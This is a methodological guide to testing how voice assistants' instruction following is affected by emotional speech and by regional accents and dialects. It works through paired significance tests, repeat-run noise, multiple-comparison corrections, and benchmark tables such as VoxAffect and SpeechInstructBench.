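A value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level, so chance alone would produce such a large imbalance less than 5% of the time. When few outcomes change, an exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test by comparing two methods on 20 problems, where the new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success. The exact test treats these nine changes as coin tosses with eight heads, and the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is about 4%.

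### InSerter's drop worked through

The published averages don't show how many of InSerter's results changed between the two conditions, so this calculation assumes that about 20% did. With 454 requests and a net loss of 18, this could mean that 54 went from pass to fail and 36 from fail to pass. For simplicity, the calculation also treats each request as a pass or fail, although the published score averages strict and loose checks.

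The standard error is then √[(0.1982 − 0.0016) / 454] = 0.0208, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 3.96 ± 4.1 points, or −0.1 to 8.0, which just includes zero. McNemar's statistic is 18² / 90 = 3.6, slightly below the threshold. Under this assumption, a real drop is plausible but not established.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that 20% of outcomes changed. If only 10% changed, the interval would run from 1.1 to 6.9 points and exclude zero. If 30% changed, it would run from −1.1 to 9.0. The result would be significant if fewer than about 19% changed.

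Tests on other changes to language models suggest that 20% is reasonable but perhaps a little high. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran IFEval on a text model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after compressing its internal numbers to four bits. The outcome changed for 14.6% of prompts: the compressed model failed 50 that the original had passed and passed 29 that the original had failed. The drop was 3.9 points, almost the same as InSerter's, but the interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.1 points and so excludes zero. It is narrower than InSerter's because IFEval has more prompts and a smaller share of them changed outcome.

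*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that gives a wider margin. For many benchmarks, the variance of the paired differences is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. For InSerter's baseline of 39.75%, that implies an interval of about ±4.5 points. But the rule comes from comparisons between different models, and a single model may be more consistent when given the same words in two voices.

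The tester should also decide in advance whether to look only for a drop or for a change in either direction. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test because they want to detect only deterioration. With 54 losses and 36 gains, that test gives a probability of about 4% and the two-sided version gives about 7%, so only the one-sided result counts as significant. A two-sided test is usually safer for voices because scores can also rise, as GLM-4-Voice's did in both altered conditions.

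A larger test would settle the matter more reliably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of requests that a paired test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a given drop at the 5% level:

*N* = (2.80 × standard deviation of the paired differences / drop)²

If 20% of outcomes change, detecting a drop of 3.96 points takes about 980 requests, more than twice as many as SpeechInstructBench has per condition. Detecting a drop of 2 points would take about 3,900.

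### Repeat runs as a noise control

Some outcomes change even when the input doesn't. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, which in theory makes the replies repeatable. Running the same command again still changed the outcome for 0.55% of the prompts. Moving the model to different hardware changed 6.3%, with 17 prompts going from pass to fail and 17 from fail to pass. Tiny rounding errors in the calculations can lead the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

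A voice test therefore needs a comparison in which the voice doesn't change. The tester plays the calm recordings twice, with the same settings and software used for the altered voice, and counts the items lost and gained between the two runs. If 15% of outcomes change between calm and angry speech but 12% change between two calm runs, chance explains most of the individual changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check, comparing two samples from the same model, which have no true difference.

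Repeated runs also make the estimate of the drop more precise. Sida Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in the model's answers, and finds that the answer noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a paired test can typically detect a difference between two models only if it is at least about 8 points. Averaging many answers per question lowers that to 2–4 points.

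The first few repeats bring most of the benefit. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour and its average score.

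If a tester runs 100 requests ten times each and enters them as 1,000 independent results, the drop will look far more certain than it is, because repeats aren't new requests. Kübler and colleagues instead average the repeats for each request and use a permutation test. A program randomly swaps the neutral and changed scores within each pair, recalculates the drop and repeats this thousands of times. If very few of these rounds produce a drop as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test also works for scores that average strict and loose results, which McNemar's test can't handle directly.

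### Floor effects

Mini-Omni scored 8.14% in both the standard and the paralinguistics condition, so its drop was zero. This is a floor effect, not evidence that the model copes well with emotional or fast speech. It already failed about 417 of the 454 requests in the standard voice, so even a voice that made it fail every request could lower its score by only 8.14 points.

Some of Mini-Omni's few passes may also be accidental. A short reply can easily avoid a forbidden word or stay under a word limit, even if the model has misunderstood the request. In VoiceBench, Mini-Omni satisfied every constraint in only 13% of IFEval requests when it received them as text, so the user's voice is not the main cause of its failures.

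Easier requests would leave more room for a drop. But keeping only the requests that the assistant passed in the neutral voice creates a bias, because their results can only change from pass to fail. In the hardware comparison by Kübler and colleagues, the score didn't change because gains offset the 17 losses. If they had kept only the 405 prompts that the model passed on the original hardware, those losses would have looked like a drop of 4.2 points. A tester who selects requests this way should use one neutral run to choose them and a fresh neutral run as the baseline.

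Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models overfit to the small set of constraints in existing tests and do worse on unfamiliar ones. They introduced 58 new constraints in the IFBench benchmark. A stronger model that has been trained on IFEval's constraints might follow them even when it recognises the speech poorly, so a voice test that used only those constraints could understate the drop.

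### Testing many voices

The more voices a tester tries, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance. The SpeechInstructBench table contains 16 drops, from eight models in two conditions. If no voice had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 56%. InSerter's 3.96-point drop is the largest of the 16, so it needs stronger evidence than a single planned comparison would.

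The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result here would need a probability below 0.3%. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest probability with that threshold, the next smallest with 5% divided by 15, and so on until one fails. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, applies Holm's method to 36 comparisons on each benchmark. Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test, which simulates how often chance alone would produce a largest drop as extreme as the one observed. Their simulation assumes that each task has its own questions. In a voice test, every voice uses the same requests, so the tester should shuffle all versions of a request together.

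The same caution applies to averages over voices. The English accent condition contains 13 × 454 = 5,902 recordings but only 454 different requests, and a request that is hard in one accent is probably hard in the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related items as a group. On a mathematics test that translates each problem into several languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the ordinary formula.

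An average can also hide a serious problem with one voice. If 12 accents cause no drop and one causes a 13-point drop, the average drop is only 1 point. Testers should therefore report each voice separately, with its lost and gained items.

Equal scores can also hide differences in which requests fail. Suppose an assistant passes 90 of 100 requests in each of three voices (calm, angry and whispered), so every drop is zero. If a different ten requests fail in each voice, only 70 pass in all three, and 30 fail in exactly one. The share of requests that pass in every voice reveals this inconsistency, but chance also lowers that share, so it should be compared with the share that pass in every one of the same number of calm runs. If 25 requests fail in exactly one of three identical calm runs, the voices can explain few of the 30 failures.

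## Testing emotional speech: anger, sadness, happiness and frustration

Irritated users often change their words as well as their tone, so either could cause a drop in instruction following. A two-by-two design separates the two by testing the same task in all four combinations, as in this invented example of instruction-following rates:

| | Calm voice | Frustrated voice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral wording | 80% | 76% |
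| Frustrated wording | 74% | 62% |

The frustrated voice alone lowers the score by 4 points, and the frustrated wording alone lowers it by 6. If the two effects added up, the score with both would be 70%. It is 62%, and statisticians call this extra 8-point drop an interaction.

### How much emotional wording can matter

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) measured the effect of emotional wording in text, without speech. They trained language models to rewrite 900 maths and science problems in six emotions while keeping every number and relationship. Eighteen models then answered the original problems and the 5,400 rewritten ones. Emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2–10 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of problems.

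In one problem, Elvis drives at 18 miles per hour, west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, which leaves him 54 miles from home. The disgusted version describes "a disgusting 5 hours" and a "pathetic" speed. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered the original correctly but gave 234, the total distance driven, for the disgusted version.

Unemotional paraphrases of similar length changed accuracy by only about 1 point, in no consistent direction, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. When Dokme and colleagues used a program to remove the emotion from the rewritten problems, the models recovered 70% of the correct answers lost to the emotional wording.

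Disgusted wording lowered scores the most on average (6.4 points), followed by fearful (5.2), sad (4.1), angry (2.6), surprised (2.4) and joyful wording (1.9). Part of the effect of disgust may come from vivid imagery, because rewrites with gross details but no emotional words also lowered scores by about 3.5 points. The ranking comes from written question answering, so it doesn't show which tone of voice would do the most harm.

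The losses may also be larger than in everyday use, because Dokme and colleagues chose the faithful rewrite of each problem that differed most from the original. Newer models lost less. GPT-5.4, for example, lost 1.2 points on school maths and 0.3 on science questions. But most models lost enough that a test of the voice's effect has to keep the wording fixed.

### How VoxAffect separates wording from voice

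Luo and colleagues applied the two-by-two design to speech. Their dataset, VoxAffect, contains 353 tasks, each in four versions, for a total of 1,412 clips. Of these tasks, 89 are instructions from IFEval, with responses checked by rules. The other 264 are multiple-choice questions and maths problems, so the overall results mainly measure question answering.

A language model wrote the frustrated wording, which had to sound impatient but keep every constraint, without adding insults, threats or new facts. One IFEval request asks what Frankenstein's bride would wear, in lowercase letters and exactly three bullet points. The frustrated version keeps these constraints but opens with "is it really that hard" and warns the assistant not to "mess up the format".

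Rewriting a request can accidentally change the task. One request told the assistant to begin by repeating the request word for word. The rewrite added "Are you serious?" to the start, making it unclear whether the assistant should repeat that too. A second check by a language model found such problems in 47 of the original 400 tasks, and Luo and colleagues removed those tasks. Three expert reviewers then checked the remaining rewrites and revised five.

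A commercial synthesiser, Doubao TTS 2.0, produced all the speech. It used the same preset voice for all four versions of each task and was instructed to sound either calm and neutral or strongly frustrated and impatient.

Despite that instruction, the frustration was mild. A program that estimates arousal (how energetic or agitated a voice sounds) scored the frustrated version higher in 76% of pairs, but a second program, which classifies emotion, labelled 82% of the frustrated clips as neutral.

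*On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* found that emotion-recognition programs are unreliable on synthetic speech, even for common emotions such as anger and sadness. Luo and colleagues therefore asked ten people to judge 15-second excerpts from 50 tasks with neutral wording. The listeners labelled 56% of the excerpts spoken in a frustrated voice as frustrated, and 25% of the calm ones. They were correct in 65.3% of 1,000 judgments (95% confidence interval 61.1–69.5%), compared with 50% for guessing.

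### Results for question answering and instruction following

Luo and colleagues tested eight end-to-end models in October 2026, six of them proprietary. With neutral wording, the frustrated voice changed overall accuracy by −2.6 to +7.7 points, depending on the model. For seven of the eight models, the confidence interval for this change included zero, so the test detected no effect.

The exception was MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which scored 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice (95% interval 3.0 to 12.2). It went from wrong to right on 36 tasks and from right to wrong on 13. The gain remained significant after Holm's correction for 24 comparisons and appeared in all four groups of tasks, but it disappeared when the wording was frustrated too. It is hard to see why a frustrated voice should improve answers only when the words are calm, so the experiment needs repeating.

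The next table shows strict prompt-level accuracy on the 89 IFEval requests only, which is the share of those requests where the model met every constraint. Each change is relative to that model's neutral baseline, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Model | Neutral baseline (%) | Frustrated voice only (points) | Frustrated wording only (points) | Both frustrated (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
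| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70.8 | −5.6 [−13.5, +2.2] | −10.1 [−18.0, −2.2] | 61.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 77.5 | −3.4 [−10.1, +3.4] | −6.7 [−14.6, 0.0] | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.7 | 0.0 [−5.6, +5.6] | +2.2 [−5.6, +10.1] | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 38.4 | 0.0 [−7.1, +7.1] | +1.2 [−7.0, +10.5] | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.9 | +1.1 [−4.5, +6.7] | −3.4 [−9.0, +2.2] | 76.4 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 33.7 | +1.1 [−4.5, +6.7] | +1.1 [−5.6, +7.9] | 30.3 |
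| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 68.5 | +5.7 [−2.3, +13.8] | +7.1 [0.0, +14.3] | 73.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 71.3 | +7.5 [−1.2, +16.2] | 0.0 [−8.4, +8.4] | 67.9 |

The frustrated voice raised instruction following by 0.8 points on average, and every model's interval includes zero. With so few requests, though, the test could easily miss a substantial effect, such as a drop of 4 or 5 points. Judging by the interval widths, a model's true score would have to change by about 8–12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

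The largest gain, 7.5 points for MiMo-V2.6-Flash with the frustrated voice, also depends on how the tester treats missing replies. The model scored 71.3% with the calm voice and 75.6% with the frustrated one, a difference of 4.3 points. The published figures fit 62 passes out of 87 scored replies in the calm voice and 62 out of 82 in the frustrated voice, with 80 requests scored in both. The 7.5-point gain comes from those 80 requests. Leaving out the missing replies is reasonable if they were technical errors. If the model failed to answer, a user would count them as failures, and the score would be 62 out of 89 in both voices.

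Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied nine fewer requests when the wording was frustrated and the voice calm. This is the only one of the 16 changes in the table whose interval excludes zero, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 comparisons. The frustrated scripts were also longer, averaging 59 words instead of 41, which may have contributed.

Frustrated users often show it in both their words and their voice. When both were frustrated, six of the eight models scored below their neutral baselines, and the average was 2.9 points lower. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the combination is worth testing on more requests, because a test of the voice alone could miss a problem that appears only when the words are frustrated too.

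Apologies can also lower a strict score, so Luo and colleagues counted phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand" in the IFEval replies and measured how long the replies were. Neither the frustrated voice nor the frustrated wording detectably changed either measure in any model.

### Whether the models detected the frustration

To find out whether the models handled the frustration or never detected it, Luo and colleagues replayed the clips and asked each model to ignore the words and label the voice "neutral" or "frustrated".

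The models detected the mild frustration in at most 3.1% of clips with neutral wording. The rate at which they labeled speech as frustrated was never more than 1.1 percentage points higher for the frustrated voice than for the calm one. On the excerpts that people also judged, people were correct 65.3% of the time and the models 48–50%, no better than guessing.

Recordings of strong acted anger served as a control. Seven of the eight models detected the anger in 73–100% of clips, and no model labelled a calm recording as frustrated, so those seven could do the task but missed the milder emotion. Muse Spark 1.3 detected only 20.8% of the angry clips, so its unchanged scores are even weaker evidence of how emotional voices affect it.

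Other questions gave similar results. When two models could choose from five emotions, they labelled almost every clip neutral or happy. In another test, they heard both versions of a request and had to choose the more frustrated one. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 50% of the time and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 53%. Gemini chose the second clip in 94% of trials, which suggests that its choice depended more on the order of the clips than on the voice.

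The models relied heavily on words, despite instructions not to. When clips had frustrated wording but a calm voice, the models labelled 40–75% of them as frustrated. On the shared excerpts, frustrated wording raised the share of "frustrated" labels by 42–60 percentage points for the models but only 13 for the human listeners.

### Four possible results

Luo and colleagues combine detection and performance into four categories, which they call regimes:

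| | Performance doesn't change | Performance changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model detects the emotion** | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| **Model doesn't detect the emotion** | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

A model counts as detecting a frustrated voice if the share of clips it labels as frustrated is more than 10 percentage points higher for the frustrated voice than for the calm one, averaged over both wordings. The same threshold applies to detecting frustrated wording, except that the comparison is between the two wordings, averaged over both voices. Performance counts as changed if accuracy rises or falls by more than 5 percentage points and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

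The 10-point threshold comes from the listening test. Nine of the ten people scored significantly above chance, and they used the label "frustrated" 26–38 points more often for the frustrated voice. The tenth person's difference was 8 points. The largest difference for any model was 3.4 points, so the classification doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

By these rules, seven models show unperceived invariance to the frustrated voice, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash shows unperceived sensitivity. All eight show genuine robustness to frustrated wording, because they often detected the frustration and their overall accuracy changed little.

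The criterion for genuine robustness is weaker than the name suggests, because an interval that includes zero shows only that the test didn't detect a change, not that the change is small. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5 points. For the effect of the frustrated voice on overall accuracy, only three of the seven "unchanged" models meet that rule: Gemini 3.8 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni. None of the seven meet it on the IFEval requests alone.

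The categories can also change with the task. If the thresholds are applied only to IFEval, Muse Spark 1.3 falls under affect-driven drift for frustrated wording, which raised its "frustrated" labels by 71 points and lowered its instruction following by 10.1 points. That result is tentative because it is the most extreme of 16, but it shows how an average dominated by question answering can hide a problem with instruction following.

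A user's emotion may alter models' behavior more often as developers train them to detect emotion. Luo and colleagues note that safety studies have already found that emotional delivery can affect whether a model refuses a request.

### What the models represent internally

A model's internal values may contain information about a voice that its label doesn't show. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell frustrated clips from calm ones using the internal values of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, the two models for which these values are openly available. When testing a classifier on a task, they left both versions of that task out of the training data so that it couldn't succeed by memorising the task's content.

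Frustrated clips were usually shorter, so a classifier could also have scored well by measuring length. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for pairs in which the frustrated clip was shorter and pairs in which it was longer, then averaged the two. A classifier that used only length would score 50%.

| Where the classifier read the model's values | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
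|---|---:|---:|
| Middle of the audio encoder | 67% | 69% |
| End of the audio stage | 63% | 55% |
| Language model, where the answer begins | 61% | 54% |

Both encoders contain some information about the frustrated voice. In MiMo-Audio, the classifier's accuracy falls to about chance by the start of the model's answer. The decline in Qwen2.5-Omni is less certain, because the intervals for its first and last accuracies overlap (62–73% and 56–67%).

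A classifier that used only 18 simple measurements, such as pitch and loudness, matched the encoder figure of 67%, so that figure isn't impressive by itself. After Luo and colleagues statistically removed those measurements and the clip length, classifiers still reached 66% and 59% in the middle layers of the two language models, so the models retained some information about the voice beyond these basic properties. Koduru and colleagues found a similar pattern for speaking style.

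These two models had the lowest instruction-following scores of the eight, so the proprietary models may process emotion differently. In some proprietary models, the voice had more effect when the wording was also frustrated. A frustrated voice raised MiMo-V2.6-Pro's "frustrated" labels by 5.9 points with frustrated wording but only 0.8 with neutral wording. Luo and colleagues expect that if later models become sensitive to emotion, performance will change first when the words and voice express the same emotion.

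### Stronger emotions and cascaded systems

VoxAffect tests instruction following with only one mild emotion, using single requests in English from one synthesiser. It uses recordings of strong anger only to test whether models can detect the emotion. The actors in those recordings spoke neutral sentences that contained no task, so the results don't show whether models follow instructions less well when a user is furious. A frustrated person may also sound different from a synthetic voice told to sound impatient.

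All eight models process audio directly. Cascaded systems transcribe it first, and there is some evidence that emotion causes transcription errors. In *BERSting at the Screams*, one speech recogniser had a word error rate of 34.4% for neutral speech, 39.1% for sadness, 40.5% for anger and 44.0% for joy. The phrases were the same for every emotion, so emotional wording can't explain the differences. The rates are high partly because the dataset includes shouting and speakers on the other side of the room.

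The order of emotions by error rate differs between recognisers. Whisper models, for example, tended to make the most errors on sad speech. In *ASR for Affective Speech*, the higher error rates for synthetic emotional speech came mainly from substituted words. These results concern speech recognition, so they don't show how much worse assistants would follow instructions.

### Anger, sadness and happiness compared

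*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared happy, angry and sad speech directly, but in role-play. The test assigns a voice model a character or a role towards the user and continues the conversation for about 22 turns on average. To compare the emotions, a synthesiser produced the user's lines again in each emotion, with the same words. The comparison included only one model, PersonaPlex, which can process speech while it is speaking.

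Another language model judged whether each reply met criteria for good interaction, staying in role, and safety. The table gives the percentage of criteria met.

| User's voice | Interaction | Persona | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 31.9 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Angry | 33.2 | 56.0 | 36.5 |
| Sad | 29.6 | 50.4 | 36.3 |
| Happy | 33.8 | 54.6 | 39.0 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores across types of speech was 4.2 points for interaction, 5.6 for persona and 4.5 for safety. Happy speech scored highest on interaction and safety, and angry speech scored highest on persona. Sad speech scored lowest on interaction and persona, while neutral speech scored lowest on safety. Angry and happy speech both scored above neutral speech on all three measures, so these results don't suggest that emotion generally makes a model perform worse.

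*RoleBreak* gives no confidence intervals or repeat runs for these scores, although one different reply early in a long conversation can affect many later ones. It also reports no listening test of whether the voices conveyed the intended emotions. They may not have, because *ASR for Affective Speech* found weak emotional arousal in much of the speech from CosyVoice2, an earlier version of the synthesiser. The criteria measure role-play rather than instruction following checked against rules.

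In *SpeechR*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found no consistent effect, this time on multiple-choice questions. They gave eleven older models the same questions in a plain voice and in an emotional voice chosen to suit the content. Five models scored higher with the emotional voice, five scored lower and one stayed the same. The changes ranged from −3.3 to +3.0 points and averaged −0.3. Because they combined all the emotions into one score, a harmful effect of anger could have cancelled out a helpful effect of happiness.

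No published test appears to report separate scores for angry, sad and happy voices on rule-checked instructions. SpeechInstructBench comes closest, but Wang and colleagues mixed the emotions with changes in speaker, speed and pitch. The evidence is therefore not enough to rank these emotions by their effect on instruction following.

Ranking the emotions would take a much larger test. If anger lowered the score by 4 points and sadness by 2, detecting the 2-point difference between them could take more than 40 times as many IFEval requests as VoxAffect has.

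## Testing accents and dialects

Wang and colleagues combined their emotional voices into a single score but reported each accent separately, so there is better evidence on how accent affects compliance with instructions checked by rules than on how anger or sadness does. The score drops in English are small and hard to distinguish from chance, but one Chinese regional voice roughly halved the best model's score.

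### Choosing accents and a reference group

A test should cover the accents of the people who use the assistant, but grouping those accents can be difficult. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, recorded 90 people for a test of banking assistants, asked them to describe their own accents, and sorted the 76 different descriptions into four groups: Scottish, Southern English, other British and non-British. The "other British" group combines Welsh, Northern Irish, Yorkshire, Manchester and Midlands speakers, so an assistant could often fail for Welsh speakers without changing the group's average much.

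Besides recording several speakers per accent, a tester can repeat the test on a second set of recordings. *VIBE* (2026), a study of whether audio models give different open-ended answers to people with different accents, repeated its accent test on recordings of 24 other speakers with different first languages. The models' ranking by accent bias was similar in both sets (a correlation of 0.76).

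The measured drop in performance for an accent depends on the reference accent. Suppose an assistant follows 80% of requests in an American accent, 84% in a Southern British one and 78% in an Indian one. The drop for the Indian accent is 2 percentage points relative to the American accent and 6 relative to the British one. Many testers use American English as the reference, but models don't always handle it best. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares the quality of replies to six English accents, with mainstream American English as the reference. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful replies to Southern British voices. These replies scored 0.59 points higher than those to Eastern European voices, the lowest-scoring group. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was only 0.14 points.

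Haq and colleagues report the gap between the best- and worst-scoring groups, which doesn't require a reference group. But that gap can't be negative, and it tends to widen as a tester adds accents, even if the assistant handles them all equally well, because chance raises some scores and lowers others.

The requests should also be unrelated to the speakers' countries. In *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, a Qwen model's accuracy was 2.8% higher with a synthetic Indonesian accent than with standard English, and 3.6% higher with a Japanese one. The researchers suggest that the accent gave the model a clue about the relevant culture. In a test of instruction following, such clues could hide a model's difficulty with the accent.

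### Labelling accent and dialect separately

A dialect can change words as well as pronunciation, so each recording needs separate labels for accent and wording. A recording labelled only "Indian English" might contain an Indian accent, an Indian expression such as "prepone" (to move a meeting to an earlier time), or both.

Typing a request in dialect tests the effect of its wording separately from pronunciation. *DiaLLM* (2026), for example, uses a written benchmark that replaces the inputs of a standard language test with versions in African American Vernacular English. If a model fails the typed version of a request as often as the spoken one, pronunciation is probably not the main problem.

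The distinction matters especially in Chinese, because people can read the same written characters aloud in very different regional pronunciations. A Cantonese voice can read a Mandarin script character by character, but a Cantonese speaker talking naturally would replace many of the words. Wang and colleagues say they used regional voices for their eight Chinese varieties but don't mention rewriting the scripts in regional wording, so their scores probably reflect pronunciation alone, and real dialect speech could be harder for voice assistants to follow.

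### English accents in SpeechInstructBench

The table gives prompt-level accuracy in percent for six of the eight models. It leaves out Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2, which scored below 10% even in the standard voice. The standard voice was presumably American, since the list of accents doesn't include American English. The last column is the average drop across the six models, in percentage points.

| Accent | InSerter | DiVA | Qwen2-Audio | Megrez | GLM-4-Voice | BLSP | Mean drop |
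|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 39.75 | 27.64 | 19.82 | 19.49 | 18.28 | 14.97 | – |
| Singaporean | 36.89 | 24.98 | 14.97 | 16.88 | 16.96 | 13.10 | 2.7 |
| Tanzanian | 35.02 | 26.62 | 18.28 | 19.86 | 16.51 | 10.35 | 2.2 |
| Nigerian | 34.36 | 25.35 | 17.62 | 17.96 | 19.02 | 13.54 | 2.0 |
| South African | 36.34 | 25.62 | 18.50 | 18.31 | 19.93 | 11.34 | 1.7 |
| Kenyan | 37.22 | 25.66 | 19.27 | 18.40 | 16.03 | 14.53 | 1.5 |
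| Indian | 38.10 | 27.53 | 19.71 | 17.19 | 16.40 | 13.76 | 1.2 |
| Filipino | 39.75 | 24.66 | 20.15 | 16.87 | 19.27 | 12.99 | 1.0 |
| Canadian | 37.11 | 26.65 | 17.95 | 17.40 | 21.80 | 12.88 | 1.0 |
| New Zealand | 39.20 | 25.99 | 17.47 | 20.61 | 17.78 | 13.10 | 1.0 |
| British | 38.19 | 25.77 | 19.60 | 19.38 | 18.83 | 14.42 | 0.6 |
| Irish | 36.67 | 26.43 | 18.50 | 19.17 | 21.03 | 14.42 | 0.6 |
| Australian | 39.20 | 27.53 | 19.38 | 18.17 | 20.26 | 13.76 | 0.3 |
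| Hong Kong | 39.75 | 26.10 | 19.68 | 19.50 | 18.72 | 14.86 | 0.2 |

InSerter scored the same with the Hong Kong and Filipino accents as with the standard voice. It scored lowest with the Nigerian accent, 5.4 points below the standard voice, which is a net loss of about 24 of the 454 requests. If about 20% of its outcomes changed between the two voices, as in the earlier calculation for InSerter, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 1.3 to 9.5 points.

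The interval excludes zero, but the Nigerian accent is the worst of 13, so the test has to account for multiple comparisons. Chance would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time in a single comparison, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.4% for 13 comparisons. Under the same assumption, chance would typically spread the scores of 13 equally easy accents over about 5 points, close to the 5.4-point spread in InSerter's scores.

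Agreement between models is better evidence. All six scored lower with the Singaporean accent than with the standard voice, and Qwen2-Audio lost 4.9 points. The four African accents had the next largest mean drops. But every model received the same synthetic recordings, so one unclear voice could have lowered all six scores. Repeating the test with other Singaporean voices would show whether the accent was responsible.

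One of the averages that Wang and colleagues published also doesn't match the individual scores. GLM-4-Voice's 13 scores average 18.66%, but the summary table lists 20.37%. Each accent uses the same number of requests, so the two figures should match. With the lower figure, the model's apparent gain from accents shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.4. Recalculating all eight models' averages from the individual scores raises the mean English drop from 0.6 points to 0.8.

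### Recorded and synthetic accents in VoiceBench

An older experiment suggests that these drops may underestimate the effect of accent in English. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested voice assistants on factual questions that people had recorded in 11 accents: American, Australian, British, Irish, Kenyan, New Zealand, Nigerian, Filipino, South African, and North and South Indian. Each assistant scored about the same with American, British and Australian speakers, but noticeably lower with Indian and Filipino speakers. The cascade handled the range of accents best, and Mini-Omni handled it worst.

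Chen and colleagues also synthesised open-ended questions in American, Australian, British and Indian accents. The pattern was similar but weaker, perhaps because, as they suspect, the synthetic accents were too mild. But the two experiments also used different questions and scoring methods, and the synthetic set left out Filipino, one of the accents that caused the most trouble in the recordings.

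SpeechInstructBench uses only synthetic voices, and its mean drops for Indian and Filipino English are just 1.2 and 1.0 points. Real speakers of those accents may well cause larger drops. VoiceBench doesn't show how much larger, because its accent experiments measure question answering and the models it tested are now old. A tester could find out by having Indian and Filipino speakers record the SpeechInstructBench requests and comparing the scores with those for the synthetic voices.

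### Chinese regional voices

Accuracy drops much more in Chinese in SpeechInstructBench. The table gives prompt-level accuracy in percent for the five models that can reply in Chinese.

| Regional voice | InSerter | Qwen2-Audio | Megrez | GLM-4-Voice | DiVA | Mean drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 32.71 | 19.23 | 18.31 | 18.31 | 15.86 | – |
| Wu (Shanghai region) | 16.93 | 13.59 | 15.32 | 10.02 | 9.21 | 7.9 |
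| Shanxi | 18.66 | 16.47 | 17.44 | 10.36 | 10.36 | 6.2 |
| Henan | 22.92 | 16.93 | 16.35 | 9.67 | 10.36 | 5.6 |
| Sichuan | 23.27 | 17.39 | 17.77 | 9.67 | 10.94 | 5.1 |
| Cantonese | 24.30 | 17.28 | 17.14 | 11.52 | 11.98 | 4.4 |
| Shandong | 27.99 | 19.12 | 16.01 | 9.56 | 10.25 | 4.3 |
| Guangxi | 32.83 | 19.35 | 19.79 | 14.86 | 13.36 | 0.8 |
| Liaoning | 36.05 | 21.38 | 17.28 | 17.16 | 13.94 | −0.3 |

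InSerter's score fell by 15.8 points with the Wu voice and 14.1 with the Shanxi voice. Judging by the number of recordings, the test had 434 Chinese requests, so InSerter passed about 68 fewer with the Wu voice. Chance can't plausibly explain a loss that large. Even if InSerter had failed every request it originally passed and passed about 73 it had originally failed, McNemar's statistic would be about 22, far above the significance threshold of 3.84.

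InSerter's eight regional scores average 25.37%, but the summary table gives 27.95%. Its average drop is therefore 7.3 points using the individual scores and 4.8 using the summary. Across all five models, the average drop is 4.3 points using the individual scores and 3.4 using the summary.

A model with a large drop can still follow more requests than one with a small drop. Megrez lost only 3.0 points with the Wu voice, but InSerter still followed slightly more requests (16.93% against 15.32%), although a Wu speaker would get poor results from either.

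Some drop is unsurprising for Wu and Cantonese, because people who know only Mandarin generally can't understand either one when spoken, and many linguists treat them as separate languages. But distance from standard Mandarin doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Henan speech is a variety of Mandarin and its mean drop is larger than that of Cantonese. The quality of the individual synthetic voices may also have affected the results.

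### The same accents in human recordings

Hu and colleagues used human speakers for the accent test in VCB Bench. The scores below are language-model ratings converted from a scale of 1 to 5 to one with a maximum of 100, so 5 points equal a quarter of a point on the original scale. The four right-hand columns show the change from the control recordings, and a negative number means a lower rating with the accent.

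| Model | Accented score | Overall change | Tianjin | Beijing | Dongbei | Sichuan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Omni | 87.59 | +0.18 | +3.76 | +4.00 | −3.20 | −2.22 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 86.85 | −0.37 | +1.24 | 0.00 | −2.40 | −0.56 |
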